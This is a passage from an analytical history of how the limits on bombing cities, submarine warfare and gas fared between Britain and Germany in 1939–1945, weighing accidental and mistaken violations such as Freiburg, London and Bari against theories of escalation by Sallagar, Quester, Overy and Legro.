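Britain and France did not respond in kind. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a view inside the RAF that German conduct in Poland had freed Britain from its declaration. On 7 September Air Commodore Slessor, the Air Staff's director of plans, proposed attacks on oil and on power stations in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. He excluded "indiscriminate attack on civilian populations as such". The government rejected the proposal.

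The British government had several reasons to hold off bombing the Ruhr. Bomber Command was small, and heavy losses could have crippled its expansion. Even accurate attacks would kill women and children, and ministers wanted neither the blame for starting this kind of warfare nor German retaliation. They preferred to wait until Germany either began strategic bombing of Britain or France or violated the neutrality of the Low Countries. The second condition had nothing to do with cities, so a German government that read only the public declaration could not have known that a land invasion of Belgium might bring British bombers to the Ruhr.

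The French were even more cautious. In October 1939 the British chiefs of staff proposed to hold the bombers back unless a German offensive in the west "looked like being decisive", and then to send them against the Ruhr in daylight. The French generals refused to approve any British action that could invite retaliation against French cities. The two governments argued about the plan at the Supreme War Council in November and again in April. Meanwhile, British bombers dropped leaflets over Germany at night.

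Hitler did not plan to keep the limit permanently. In a memorandum he read to his commanders on 10 October, he wrote that the "ruthless employment" of the air force against Britain's will to resist would follow "at the given moment". Sallagar reads the phrase less as a plan than as a sign that Hitler would use any means available. Either way, Hitler kept the choice of timing for himself, and the memorandum did not make it depend on anything Britain did.

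### Freiburg, 10 May 1940

On 10 May Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. That afternoon bombs fell on Freiburg, a German town near the French border, and killed 57 people, 22 of them children. German officials blamed enemy aircraft, called the attack a breach of international law and threatened retaliation.

The aircraft that bombed Freiburg were German. The state of Baden-Württemberg commissioned an inquiry in 1954, and Hoch (1956), in *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, reconstructed the flight. Nine Heinkel 111 bombers left Landsberg in Bavaria shortly after 14:30 to attack an airfield at Dijon. Three of them, under a lieutenant whom Hoch calls S., lost the others in cloud over the Black Forest. S. saw a large town with an airfield through a gap in the cloud, mistook it for a French town and bombed it. His group commander estimated that S. had only a fraction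 of a minute to identify the target, set a complicated bombsight and release the bombs. Of the 69 bombs later counted on the ground, 10 had hit the airfield and 11 had fallen around the main station. Twenty-five did not explode.

The unexploded bombs settled the question. On 16 May an ordnance unit reported in secret that one of them was "without doubt" a German 50-kilogram bomb. Its whistle, a device that made a falling bomb scream, had been repaired with both rivets and screws, which pointed to three German airfields. The next day an intelligence officer noted that no bombers had left two of them at the relevant time. The third was Landsberg, where three Heinkels had landed early, at 17:20.

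Observers on a hill outside Freiburg recognised the Heinkels at once and reported them as German. About fifteen years later, the air force's intelligence chief recalled that Hermann Göring, its commander, was furious when he first heard the news and ordered an investigation, but was rubbing his hands by late evening, as the radio blamed the enemy. An adjutant recalled, also about fifteen years later, that Göring told Hitler the bombers' nationality was unclear. Documents of 16 and 17 May are firmer evidence than these recollections, and show that the air force had the facts within a week and did not correct the public account.

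A second official version appeared in December 1947, when the Baden state chancellery announced that Hitler had ordered the attack on Freiburg. Hoch found that this claim came from one man's unchecked private opinion. The institute that published his work concluded that the bombing of Freiburg had no further bearing on how unrestricted air war began. That is fair as a judgement on who started it, but a writer who kept the town's wartime record recalled that everybody in Freiburg was convinced the aircraft were the enemy's. For them, the Allies had broken the limit on the first day of the campaign.

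### Mönchengladbach, 11/12 May

French officials told Hoch that their bombers had attacked nothing in Germany before the night of 10/11 May, because they did not want to give the stronger German air force a pretext for reprisals. That night nine British bombers attacked supply routes near Geldern, Kleve and Wesel, close to the Dutch border. The next night the RAF bombed Mönchengladbach, aiming at the roads and railways behind the German advance.

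The historian Richard Overy, in an article for OUPblog, treats this as the start of a campaign in which the RAF attacked targets in or near German towns on every night that the weather allowed. He calls the belief that Germany started the bombing war one of the "persistent myths of 1940". He is right about Germany and Britain attacking each other's home territory, but not about the war as a whole, because Germany had bombed Warsaw eight months earlier.

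The British could argue with some justification that they were still keeping their promise, since railways that carry an invading army are military objectives. But people in Mönchengladbach experienced a night raid on their town. Both descriptions are accurate, and the declarations of 1939 did not specify which one should determine whether the promise had been broken.

### Rotterdam, 14 May

By 14 May German troops held the south of Rotterdam and the Dutch held the north. The local German commander, General Rudolf Schmidt, threatened to destroy the city unless it surrendered. The Dutch commander, Colonel Pieter Scharroo, returned the ultimatum because it had no name or signature. Schmidt wrote a second one with a later deadline and asked for the planned air attack to be delayed.

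About 90 bombers were already on their way in two groups. The radio message did not reach them in time, so German troops fired red flares, the agreed signal to turn back. Most of the smaller group saw the flares and turned back. The larger group bombed the centre of the city, roughly three hours before the new deadline. More than 800 people died. Historians still argue whether commanders above Schmidt wanted the attack to go ahead regardless.

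Much of the literature treats the bombing of Rotterdam as support for a ground assault. Postma (2019), in *Spare Them the Fate of Warsaw!*, a thesis by a Dutch air force officer, argues that it was also coercion. On the same day, the Germans threatened Utrecht and other cities. At 16:50 the Dutch commander-in-chief, Henri Winkelman, ordered his forces to lay down their arms, although he could have held out for a time. That evening he told the nation on the radio that Utrecht had been at risk of the same fate as Rotterdam. The failed recall is evidence that the German commander in Rotterdam did not want the bombing at that hour, but not that Germany was sparing cities, because the threat to Utrecht was deliberate.

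The ministers who met in London the next day could hardly have known about the flares. Allied accounts later in the war put the dead at 30,000, more than thirty times the actual number.

### The War Cabinet's decision and the first Ruhr raid

On 15 May, five days after Winston Churchill became prime minister, the War Cabinet allowed Bomber Command to attack industrial targets in Germany east of the Rhine. Until then, its bombers could attack only "purely military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". They could now attack targets "as closely related as possible to purely military establishments", a phrase that could cover an oil refinery or a factory in the middle of a town.

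Sallagar attributes the decision to the desperate position of the Allied armies and to the Cabinet's interpretation of the bombing of Rotterdam. He calls it the last identifiable firebreak Britain crossed on the way to bombing cities. In his view, the ministers did not see how serious the step was and believed they could stop whenever they chose.

*Understanding Optimism* (Wang, 2026) reports that 96 bombers set off that night on the first raid, against 16 targets in the Ruhr, including refineries, railways and factories. Only 24 crews claimed to have found their targets, and 16 aircraft dropped no bombs, so at least 56 must have dropped theirs elsewhere. The raid damaged one of nine refineries.

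British crews had orders to bomb refineries, but a German official who plotted the craters would have found many of them nowhere near one. He could have concluded either that the crews were lost, which was usually true, or that they were aiming at houses.

### The summer raids

On 24 May Hitler issued a directive authorising the air force to attack Britain in full strength as soon as it had aircraft to spare. The campaign was to begin with a crushing reprisal for the British attacks on the Ruhr. No attack on that scale came for more than three months, during which Germany defeated France and waited for Britain to negotiate. In a further directive on 1 August, Hitler ordered an intensified air war against Britain but reserved for himself any decision on terror attacks as reprisals.

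Göring similarly restricted his commanders. On 19 August, according to Sarkar's *Saturday, 7 September 1940*, he reserved for himself the right to order raids on London and Liverpool. In July and August, then, German policy was to leave London alone until the leadership decided otherwise. This limit was closer to a threat held in reserve than to a bargain, and neither Hitler nor Göring told the British about it.

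Churchill was considering far more than attacks on refineries. In July he wrote that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers would bring Germany down. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the proceedings of a military history congress, quotes the passage. Bomber Command could not have carried out such an attack in 1940. It kept sending small forces at night, and people in western Germany still had to take shelter.

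### Were the August bombs on London an error?

On the night of 24/25 August German bombs fell on central London. According to the usual account, given in the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*, this was a mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin in retaliation, and Hitler took revenge with an all-out attack on London.

Sarkar gives the fullest account of how German crews bombed London by mistake. They meant to attack Rochester, on the River Medway in Kent, and the oil terminal at Thameshaven, on the Thames east of London. Hitler had forbidden attacks on the capital without his permission. Göring was furious. He demanded reports identifying the crews and promised to post each aircraft's captain to the infantry. Sallagar and the congress proceedings also call the bombing accidental.

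HistoryNet disputes this in an article that presents the diary of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, as proof that the Nazi leaders had planned the raid of 24 August well in advance. On 7 August Goebbels wrote of a massive attack on England and a first "taste test" for London. A week later he predicted revenge measures that would leave English villages in ruins. On 31 August he expected "new night attacks" and did not mention an accident.

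None of these entries mentions a raid on London on 24 August, and "new" attacks need not mean new attacks on London. The entry of 7 August is about the general air offensive against Britain, which was due to begin within days. It is good evidence that Goebbels expected London to suffer soon, but a group of crews could still have bombed the city by mistake before anyone gave the order. The lack of any mention of an accident proves little, because Goebbels wrote nothing for several days after the British raid on Berlin and had no reason to record a navigation error that embarrassed the air force.

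The article's better argument relies on the Battle of Britain Historical Society, which found that bombs hit different parts of London at different times, some before 1:30 and others after 3:00, and that some aircraft seem to have come from the west. This counts against the popular version, in which two lost aircraft dropped all the bombs, but it does not show that anybody ordered the raid. Several crews can get lost on one night, especially over a blacked-out country, and the crews of the three Heinkels at Freiburg got lost together in daylight.

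HistoryNet also suggests that the story of an accident may come from Nazi apologists. Even if some apologists have used the story, it could still be true. An error on 24 August also does not make the German leaders innocent, given what they had already done in Poland and what they ordered two weeks later. The article cites no historian who accepts its reading of the diary, and Sallagar and the congress proceedings both contradict that reading.

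The crews probably bombed London by mistake. The main reasons to think so are Hitler's ban and Göring's search for the crews, which would have been pointless if he had ordered the raid himself. The evidence is weaker than for Freiburg, where Hoch matched a bomb to an airfield and the airfield to a flight. Nobody has published comparable proof for London, and Sarkar and the RAF Museum call the bombing an error without proving it.

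Overy treats the question as less important, because bombs had been falling in and around London since mid-August and Britain had been bombing German towns since May. On his account, the night of 24 August was one more incident in an air war already three months old, and the usual story begins too late.

### Berlin

Churchill responded before finding out whether the Germans had meant to bomb London. "Now that they have begun to molest the capital," he told the chief of the Air Staff, he wanted the RAF to hit them hard, and in Berlin. The following night Hampden and Wellington bombers set out for the city. Their targets were armament factories and Tempelhof airport, so formally this was not a reprisal against civilians. Britain did not first warn Germany or ask whether its bombers had been aiming for Rochester and Thameshaven, though Germany was unlikely to answer truthfully in the middle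 of a battle.

Cloud covered Berlin, and most of the bombs fell in the countryside to the south. Those that hit the suburbs injured two people and destroyed a chalet. The effect on opinion was much larger, because Göring had assured Germans that the RAF would never reach them. British bombers returned to Berlin several times over the next ten days.

In a speech at the Sportpalast in Berlin on 4 September, Hitler said that British airmen came by night because they dared not come by day, and that they indiscriminately bombed residential areas, farms and villages. He said Germany would now answer "night for night". If the British dropped two, three or four thousand kilograms of bombs, the Germans would drop 150,000 to 400,000 kilograms or more. If the British announced large attacks on German cities, "we will erase theirs!"

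The speech had some features of a lawful reprisal. Hitler named the enemy's breach, announced his response in public and presented it as a way to stop the night raids. But the response was badly disproportionate, since on his own figures it would be about 40 to 200 times as heavy as the offence. He was also wrong about British intentions. The RAF was still aiming at particular factories, railways and airfields, but it mostly missed them, and people in the Ruhr who had spent the summer sheltering in cellars would have found his version believable.

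### London, 7 September

On the afternoon of 7 September, 348 German bombers and 617 fighters crossed the Channel. The German plan divided London into an eastern area with the docks and a western area with power stations and supply depots. British commanders expected another attack on their airfields and placed their fighters to protect them, which let much of the German force through. The docks and the crowded streets around them burned. More bombers, guided by the fires, attacked from shortly after eight in the evening until half past four the next morning.

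Overy argues that Germany planned its raids on London as the last stage of preparation for a landing in England on 15 September. The raids were meant to cause panic and hamper the government. German propaganda called the first one a "vengeance attack", and the usual account agrees. This was easy to claim, in Overy's view, because the demand for reprisals in western Germany had become hard to ignore by then, though the raids had already been ordered. Sallagar also treats the British raids on Berlin as Hitler's excuse and thinks the escalation would have come without them. Even the RAF Museum, which describes the bombing as revenge, quotes Göring on 3 September giving a military reason, namely that the RAF was nearly finished and London was the next target.

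Overy and Sallagar have the stronger case on the purpose of the raid, but the timing is less clear. Hitler's ban on bombing London was in force on 24 August but no longer in force by 7 September. Between those dates, Berlin was bombed and the planned invasion drew closer. In Overy's account, the orders came before the propaganda, but not necessarily before the first bombs fell on Berlin.

### Coventry and Mannheim

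Germany had not won control of the air by 15 September, and Hitler put off the invasion. The bombing continued, but according to Overy its aim was now to blockade Britain by destroying ports, warehouses and food stocks. On the night of 14 November about 450 bombers attacked Coventry, a centre of aircraft-engine production, and killed more than 500 people. The Germans wanted to hit the engine and component firms so that the RAF could not defend the ports. In public they presented the raid as retaliation for a British attack on Munich six days earlier.

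Overy notes that Hitler rejected pure terror bombing and that his air force considered attacks on housing a waste. But it made no effort to avoid civilian deaths. When it bombed the factories in Coventry, which stood among houses, the fires destroyed much of the medieval centre. Few people in Britain saw the raid as an attack on engine works.

In October Churchill was still resisting calls to bomb German civilians. "My dear sir, this is a military and not a civilian war," he told a member of Parliament. In an early opinion poll, 46% of Londoners were for bombing German civilians and 46% were against. In December the War Cabinet nevertheless approved a raid designed to cause as much destruction as possible in a single German town, in return for the bombing of Coventry and other British cities.

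The raid on Mannheim on the night of 16/17 December 1940 was the first British raid of the war in which the town itself was the target. Of the 134 bombers that set out, those with experienced crews went first to set fire to the centre so that the others could aim at the flames. The fires were scattered and 34 people died, far fewer than the planners had hoped for. Overy argues that British bombing in these months was not generally intended as revenge for the German raids, but Mannheim is the clearest exception.

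Each side could trace its own actions back to something the enemy had done first, or appeared to have done:

| Event | What the attacker intended | How the other side read it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, September 1939 | To force a besieged city to surrender; how far terror was a separate aim is disputed | Many in the RAF thought that Germany had broken its promise | None in kind; Britain and France held back |
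| Freiburg, 10 May 1940 | To bomb a French airfield; German crews lost their way | The German public heard that the enemy had done it | A German threat of retaliation |
| Mönchengladbach, 11/12 May | To cut roads and railways behind the German advance | Later, in Germany, part of a campaign against towns | None at once |
| Rotterdam, 14 May | To break the Dutch defence; the local commander tried to postpone the attack | In London, a deliberate attack on a city | Helped to prompt the Cabinet decision of 15 May |
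| Ruhr, 15/16 May | To hit oil, railways and factories | Indiscriminate bombing | Hitler's directive of 24 May, which ordered a reprisal that did not come for months |
| London, 24/25 August | Probably to bomb Rochester and Thameshaven | An attack on the capital | The raid on Berlin the next night |
| Berlin, 25/26 August | To hit factories and an airport, in answer to the bombs on London | An attack on civilians | Hitler's speech of 4 September |
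| London, 7 September | To prepare for invasion; presented at home as revenge | The start of all-out bombing | Continued British raids on Germany |
| Coventry, 14 November | To destroy engine and component works | An attack on a whole city | Cabinet approval for a raid on a German town |
| Mannheim, 16/17 December | To burn the centre of a town | One more raid in a series that had begun in May | Both sides went on bombing cities |

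## Why the limit on bombing cities failed and the limit on gas held

Britain and Germany entered the war with three limits that both governments said they wanted. Besides the promises about bombing, both had accepted the London Protocol of 1936, under which a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. They had also pledged to each other not to use gas first. The submarine limit was mostly gone within weeks and the limit on bombing cities within about a year, but the limit on gas lasted until Germany surrendered. Accidents tested all three limits, and Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, asks why only some of them led to escalation. The enemies and the stakes were the same each time, so neither explains the difference.

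### Error, bargain, small steps or pretext

Four other explanations cover only the bombing. In the most familiar one, German crews who had lost their way bombed London in August 1940, and the reprisals that followed ended the limit. This explanation holds only if both governments still meant to spare cities then, Britain thought the attack was deliberate, and neither side would have launched its next raid without the one before.

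It is uncertain whether Churchill thought the raid was deliberate. Sallagar thinks the British must have assumed it was, since the Germans had already bombed other ports and an invasion seemed close. Legro suspects that Churchill knew it wasn't. Only twelve aircraft took part and four people died, which was very little for a planned attack on a capital. On 20 July, Churchill had also raised the idea of bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. Legro adds that British intelligence may have intercepted Hitler's ban on bombing London, but this comes from a single uncorroborated interview. The July planning is also weak evidence, because a government that expects an attack on its capital will prepare a reply.

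The weakest premise is that both sides still meant to spare cities. British bombers had been attacking targets in German towns since May, and German staffs were planning to bomb London before any bomb fell on its centre. Sallagar quotes a memorandum of 30 June in which General Alfred Jodl, operations chief at the German high command, listed "periodic terror attacks, proclaimed as reprisals" among the means of breaking Britain's will. A draft directive of 13 August proposed a "ruthless air attack on London", if possible the day before the landing, so that fleeing civilians would block the roads.

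Jodl's memorandum is the best support for Overy's view, in his OUPblog article, that vengeance was a public label for raids already planned. The memorandum used that label eight weeks before the first raid on Berlin. Sallagar goes too far when he adds that Britain had not yet given any occasion for reprisals, because the RAF had been bombing the Ruhr for six weeks by then. The order for the main assault also came later than Overy's account suggests. Göring asked his commanders for plans on 29 August, and the high command's diary recorded Hitler's permission on 30 August, when British bombers had already attacked Berlin twice. Those raids may have decided the date of an assault that was already planned.

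Overy treats the assault as preparation for the landing, but Sallagar thinks it was a way out of the landing, which Hitler had advertised to the world and which his army and navy doubted they could carry out. Destroying London would let him drop the invasion without humiliation. The naval staff complained on 12 September that the air war was "outside the framework" of the invasion plan. Two days later Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, advised cancelling the invasion only when the air war was at its most successful, to avoid a loss of prestige, and Hitler agreed. Sallagar admits that no record survives of how Hitler reached his decision. On either reading, Hitler was trying to solve a German military problem that British compliance would not have solved.

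George Quester, an American political scientist, took the bombing limit more seriously as a bargain. *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* points out that people remember gas as the great exception in a total war and overlook the restraints on bombing. Those restraints count as a bargain only if each side held back at least partly because the other did, and some German evidence fits that account. On 14 September, a week into the assault on London, the air force's chief of staff asked for permission to bomb residential areas freely. According to the diary of General Halder, the army's chief of staff, Hitler replied that attacks meant to cause mass panic must be left until last, and the entry mentions possible retaliation against German cities. Sallagar doubts that Hitler was serious, since bombs were by then falling all over London, but the remark suggests that Hitler still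 took the safety of German cities into account.

Quester's later book, *Deterrence Before Hiroshima* (1966), suggests that the bargain ended because Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London instead of the RAF's fighter bases. If so, Britain would have broken the limit on purpose, because the limit had become more useful to Germany. Legro finds the idea plausible mainly because it matches what later happened, but notes that there is little direct evidence for it. The timing also counts against it. The Germans began to concentrate on the fighter bases on 24 August, one day before Churchill called for the raid on Berlin, and the fighter force was not in serious trouble until about two weeks later.

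Sallagar explains the British side as a gradual widening of targets, which required neither an error nor a calculated breach. In 1939 the chiefs of staff had sorted possible air action into classes of rising severity. One class covered targets closely related to military establishments, such as oil plants. The most severe covered anything that would weaken the enemy's war effort, regardless of civilian deaths. In May 1940 the Cabinet let the bombers attack the oil plants, and after that, Sallagar argues, Britain had no clear line left to cross. In June a directive added other industrial targets and forests. In October another directive singled out industrial targets in large towns, where bombing would do most to lower morale. In February 1942 the Cabinet made civilian morale the main target.

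Each of these steps approved what the crews were already doing. Bomber Command had switched mainly to night flying in April 1940, and at night its crews could rarely hit anything smaller than a town. The historian Noble Frankland, whom Sallagar quotes, concluded that the only alternatives to bombing whole towns were to bomb by day or to give up strategic bombing. This pattern explains very well how Britain reached a policy that its ministers had rejected in 1939. It does not fit the Mannheim raid, where ministers knew they were approving an attack on a town, or German policy, in which Sallagar himself finds a few large decisions by Hitler.

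The steps were also hard to reverse. Overy notes that German leaders continued the bombing over the winter even though Hitler had little faith in it. Stopping would have angered people at home and made Britain look stronger. It might also have shown Stalin that Britain was no longer Hitler's priority, while Germany was secretly preparing to attack the Soviet Union.

### The first limit to fall

Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs influence what a service buys and trains for, and so which accidents its crews are likely to have. They also affect how a government responds to the enemy's accidents, because ministers in wartime depend on the services for information and options. Legro expects a service to treat an enemy accident as deliberate and press for escalation if the forbidden method suits its way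 of fighting, and to play the accident down if it doesn't.

The first accident came on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. The German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* off Ireland, and 112 people died. Hitler wanted to avoid a wider war with Britain and the United States, and the submarine captains had clear orders to follow the rules. U-30's captain, Lemp, said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser because she was zigzagging without lights. In fact she was lit and was not zigzagging, and on that clear evening he was close enough to see that she carried no guns. Hitler and Raeder could not believe that a German submarine was responsible. Karl Dönitz, who had trained the captains to be aggressive and to attack merchant shipping, thought it quite possible.

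Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the Protocol. German submarine officers then cited these measures when they asked for permission to attack merchant ships freely, and by October Germany was largely doing this against Britain. Britain did not do the same until the spring of 1940.

British crews made a different kind of mistake. The Royal Navy looked down on submarine attacks on trade and used its submarines mainly to gather intelligence and attack warships. On 10 September one of them, the *Triton*, sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*, by mistake. In December the *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, and a German aircraft drove him off. By Legro's account the *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the captain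 could lawfully have torpedoed her without warning.

### How the theories score

Legro compares his theory with three others. The first is based on friction, the Prussian military writer Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion and chance that upset plans in war. It suggests that accidents and escalation are most likely where fighting is intense and information poor. The second is based on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. It predicts escalation where striking first brings a large advantage. The third, traditional organisation theory, predicts that all armed forces will want freedom of action and will use any method they have practised.

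The table shows whether each theory predicts an accident or unintended escalation. A question mark means the theory makes no clear prediction.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines: *Oxley* | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarines: *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarines: *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
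| Bombing: Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bombing: Germany | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gas: Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gas: Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correct answers out of seven | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | |

Legro's perfect score is less impressive because he proposed the theory, chose the cases and judged the results himself. The *Oxley* should probably not count, because sinking one's own submarine does not break a limit. Still, the comparison shows a weakness in the rival theories, which predict the same behavior for both navies and for both air forces and so must be wrong about one of each pair. Legro (1996), in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, calls decisions on the use of force "least likely" cases for a cultural explanation, since outside pressures ought to dominate in war. His evidence on the navies is strong because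 much of it, such as training and doctrine, dates from before the accidents.

The bombing cases are weaker. Legro says that Germany ignored the first British raids in May 1940 and that Hitler put them down to somebody losing his head or to the RAF acting on its own. But Hitler's directive of 24 May ordered a reprisal once aircraft were free. Legro acknowledges that the German air force was busy in France at the time, and his theory cannot easily distinguish a service that dislikes a method from one that has no aircraft to spare. The entry for Germany is "No" only because Legro counts its response in May and not its bombing of London that September.

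His account of British culture is more convincing. Hugh Trenchard, who built up the RAF after the First World War, taught that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the material effect by 20 to 1. Churchill doubted this for years but accepted it in the summer of 1940, when bombers were almost the only means Britain had of hitting Germany. But the RAF already held these beliefs in September 1939, when the government refused to let it bomb the Ruhr even after the raids on Warsaw. Culture can explain why Britain turned to bombing, but the collapse of the Allied armies better explains why it did so in May 1940.

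A simpler explanation, which Legro doesn't test in his table, is that countries abandon a limit when keeping it becomes a military handicap. A submarine that surfaces to search a ship gives up its main protection, as the *Salmon* did. Bombers that had to spare towns could hardly attack German industry at night. Going without gas was little handicap to either side. Legro's best reply is that the Royal Navy neglected submarine attacks on trade even though, for most of the 1930s, it expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. A navy may therefore overlook a useful weapon if using it doesn't fit its idea of war. The simpler explanation is also hard to separate from the cultural one, because a service's beliefs affect how much of a handicap it thinks a limit is.

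### What held the limit on gas

The limit on gas held between Germany and its main enemies in Europe, but it applied only to warfare. Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps.

Several incidents could have ended the limit on gas. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, killing or injuring several Germans. The German command assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors decided that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen and let the matter drop.

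Fear of retaliation in kind explains much of this caution. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japan's use of gas in China because India was vulnerable to gas attack. The same year Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The British chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

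Fear cannot be the whole explanation, since both sides had also been afraid of bombing. The threat of bombing may have lost its force once it was carried out. When London was under attack every night, as Sallagar notes, Britain was already suffering the worst that the German air force could do, so restraint no longer protected it. The threat of gas still deterred both sides because it was not carried out during the war.

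Unreadiness for gas warfare mattered most in the early years. In late 1940 British commanders in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and suggested threatening to retaliate with gas. The War Office refused, partly because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat. It decided that nobody should publicise any Italian use of gas. By 1943 the Allies were shipping gas bombs to Italy, so unreadiness cannot explain why they held back until the end of the war.

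The soldiers' distaste for gas may have outlasted the shortages. British officers remembered gas from the previous war as a weapon that involved civilian chemists in military affairs and complicated the battlefield. The RAF preferred high explosive and incendiaries, and in 1944 the chiefs of staff did not want aircraft to carry gas in place of those bombs. German doctrine depended on fast movement, and gas slowed an advancing army and burdened its supply lines.

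Legro thinks distaste alone explains British restraint in 1944, when India was no longer at risk and the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. But they may have feared Germany, which could still have gassed British cities. Germany's own conduct in 1945 suggests fear instead of distaste. Its army was no longer advancing, so the objection that gas slows an advance no longer applied, yet its commanders took great care to move gas stocks out of the Allies' path and avoid giving them a pretext. Fear and distaste were both reasons for restraint in nearly every case, and historians cannot confidently tell from the record how much each contributed.

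A breach of the gas limit should also be easier to recognise. Any gas attack was unlawful, whereas a raid on a railway yard could be lawful and still look like an attack on the streets around it. The RAF's ordinary operations over Germany therefore produced apparent violations on many nights, while there were only a handful of gas incidents in almost six years. But when an incident did happen, the evidence was not much clearer than with bombs. In 1941 the German command did not accept twelve men's mustard gas wounds as proof that Soviet forces had begun using gas, largely because it did not want to believe it.

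### Bari, December 1943

The worst accident involving gas happened at Bari, a port in southern Italy that the Allies were using. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour and hit the American supply ship *John Harvey*, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs of 100 pounds each. The Allies wanted the bombs nearby in case Germany used gas first. The mustard gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and drifted over the town in clouds. Legro, relying on a popular history by Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman, gives a toll of some 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them killed by the contaminated water and air. That figure covers the whole raid, and he gives no separate count for the gas.

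The Allies covered it up by imposing strict censorship at military bases and allowing medical reports to describe the gas injuries only in general terms. When it became clear that the secret would get out, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, prepared a statement that the Allies would not use gas "unless or until the enemy does so first" but were fully prepared to retaliate. This gave both the assurance and the threat that a conditional limit needs. Without the statement, Germany might have taken a shipload of mustard gas as a sign that the Allies were about to attack with it.

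Legro contrasts this silence with Britain's quick response to the bombs on London. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Allied command could find out that the gas at Bari was its own, while Churchill could only guess what the German crews had meant to do. Freiburg is a closer match, because the German command also learned within days that the bombs were its own. Germany blamed the enemy for Freiburg, while the Allies blamed nobody for Bari and tried to keep it quiet. This supports the view that governments exploit some accidents and conceal others. But it fits poorly with Legro's theory, which predicts that a country whose air force had little interest in bombing cities would not have used the accident for propaganda.

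An incident at Anzio, also in Italy, suggests that direct communication between enemies can also contain an accident. According to a later account by a British wartime propaganda official, a German shell hit an Allied depot and released gas that drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart at once that the release was unintended, and the German believed him, although a lie would have put him at a disadvantage. The story depends on one man's account, but if it is true, the two commanders communicated in a way that neither government had tried in August 1940.

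### If no bomb had fallen on London in August 1940

The familiar story of error and retaliation is the only account which implies that the cities might have been spared if the German crews had found their targets on 24 August. Even if that account is right, another crew would probably have got lost soon, since both air forces were flying over blacked-out country every night.

If Quester is right about Churchill's motive, the limit would have lasted until Britain stood to gain by breaking it. That moment was close, because the fighter force was in real difficulty by early September. Churchill could then have bombed Berlin without waiting for an accident. Overy and Sallagar would expect the assault on London to come anyway. Sallagar would also expect German towns to suffer, because British crews could not hit smaller targets at night.

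Legro's theory implies that Britain would have gone on to bomb German cities, since the RAF was built and trained for it, but it offers no strong reason for the German air force to start bombing London unprovoked. The documents of June and August suggest that the reason came from Hitler, Göring and the high command, who needed some way to finish the war with Britain.

German towns would almost certainly not have been spared. The RAF was already attacking targets in them, and the events over London in August did not affect its crews' poor accuracy. London's fate is less certain, because Hitler lifted his ban only after the raids on Berlin. Without them he might have waited some weeks longer, perhaps until bad weather made a landing impossible. A ban that lasted into October could have meant a much smaller assault that year. But Hitler had never offered the ban to the British as a bargain,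 so they could not have deliberately acted to preserve it.

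## What mistaken violations do to reciprocal restraint

A side that keeps a limit only as long as its enemy does has to judge each apparent violation, often before it knows who ordered the act or whether anybody did. If it retaliates every time, it will eventually punish an enemy that was keeping the limit, but if it never retaliates, the enemy can break the limit without consequence. A sensible policy depends on how much a single report proves and on what a mistaken response would lead to later.

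### How an apparent violation misleads

A weapon can go astray and kill people its users did not mean to attack, as happened at Freiburg and probably in London in 1940.

A soldier can also violate the laws of war without orders. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), a formal model of those laws, explains why a government that wants to comply may tolerate such violations. Watching soldiers takes resources, and every soldier the government catches is one fewer at the front. In the model, the government watches closely enough to deter all violations when detection takes fewer resources than average, and does not watch at all when it takes more. The all-or-nothing result comes from the model's simple equations, but the mechanism is plausible. Where violations are hard to detect, repeated violations are weak evidence about what the government wants.

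Some reports are false because a sensor fails, a frightened witness exaggerates, or a rumour spreads, like the one that reached German East Africa in 1914. Others are deceptions. A belligerent can blame the enemy for its own bombs, and a third party that wants a wider war could stage an attack.

A lawful strike is hardest to recognise when the observer cannot see the target's military purpose. On 18 July 2026 Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, at Kotovsk in the Tambov region and Elektrostal near Moscow. Teslova (2026), in *FACTBOX*, counts seven dead at Kotovsk and one at Elektrostal. The warehouses were far from the front and belonged to a company known for clothes, books and toys. According to Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, the first reports made it seem plausible that Ukraine had copied Russia's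 attacks on civilians, which would be a war crime. President Volodymyr Zelensky then said that the warehouses supplied components for drones and navigation equipment. If that was true, they were probably military objectives, and the strikes could be lawful as long as the expected civilian harm was not excessive and Ukraine took precautions to limit it.

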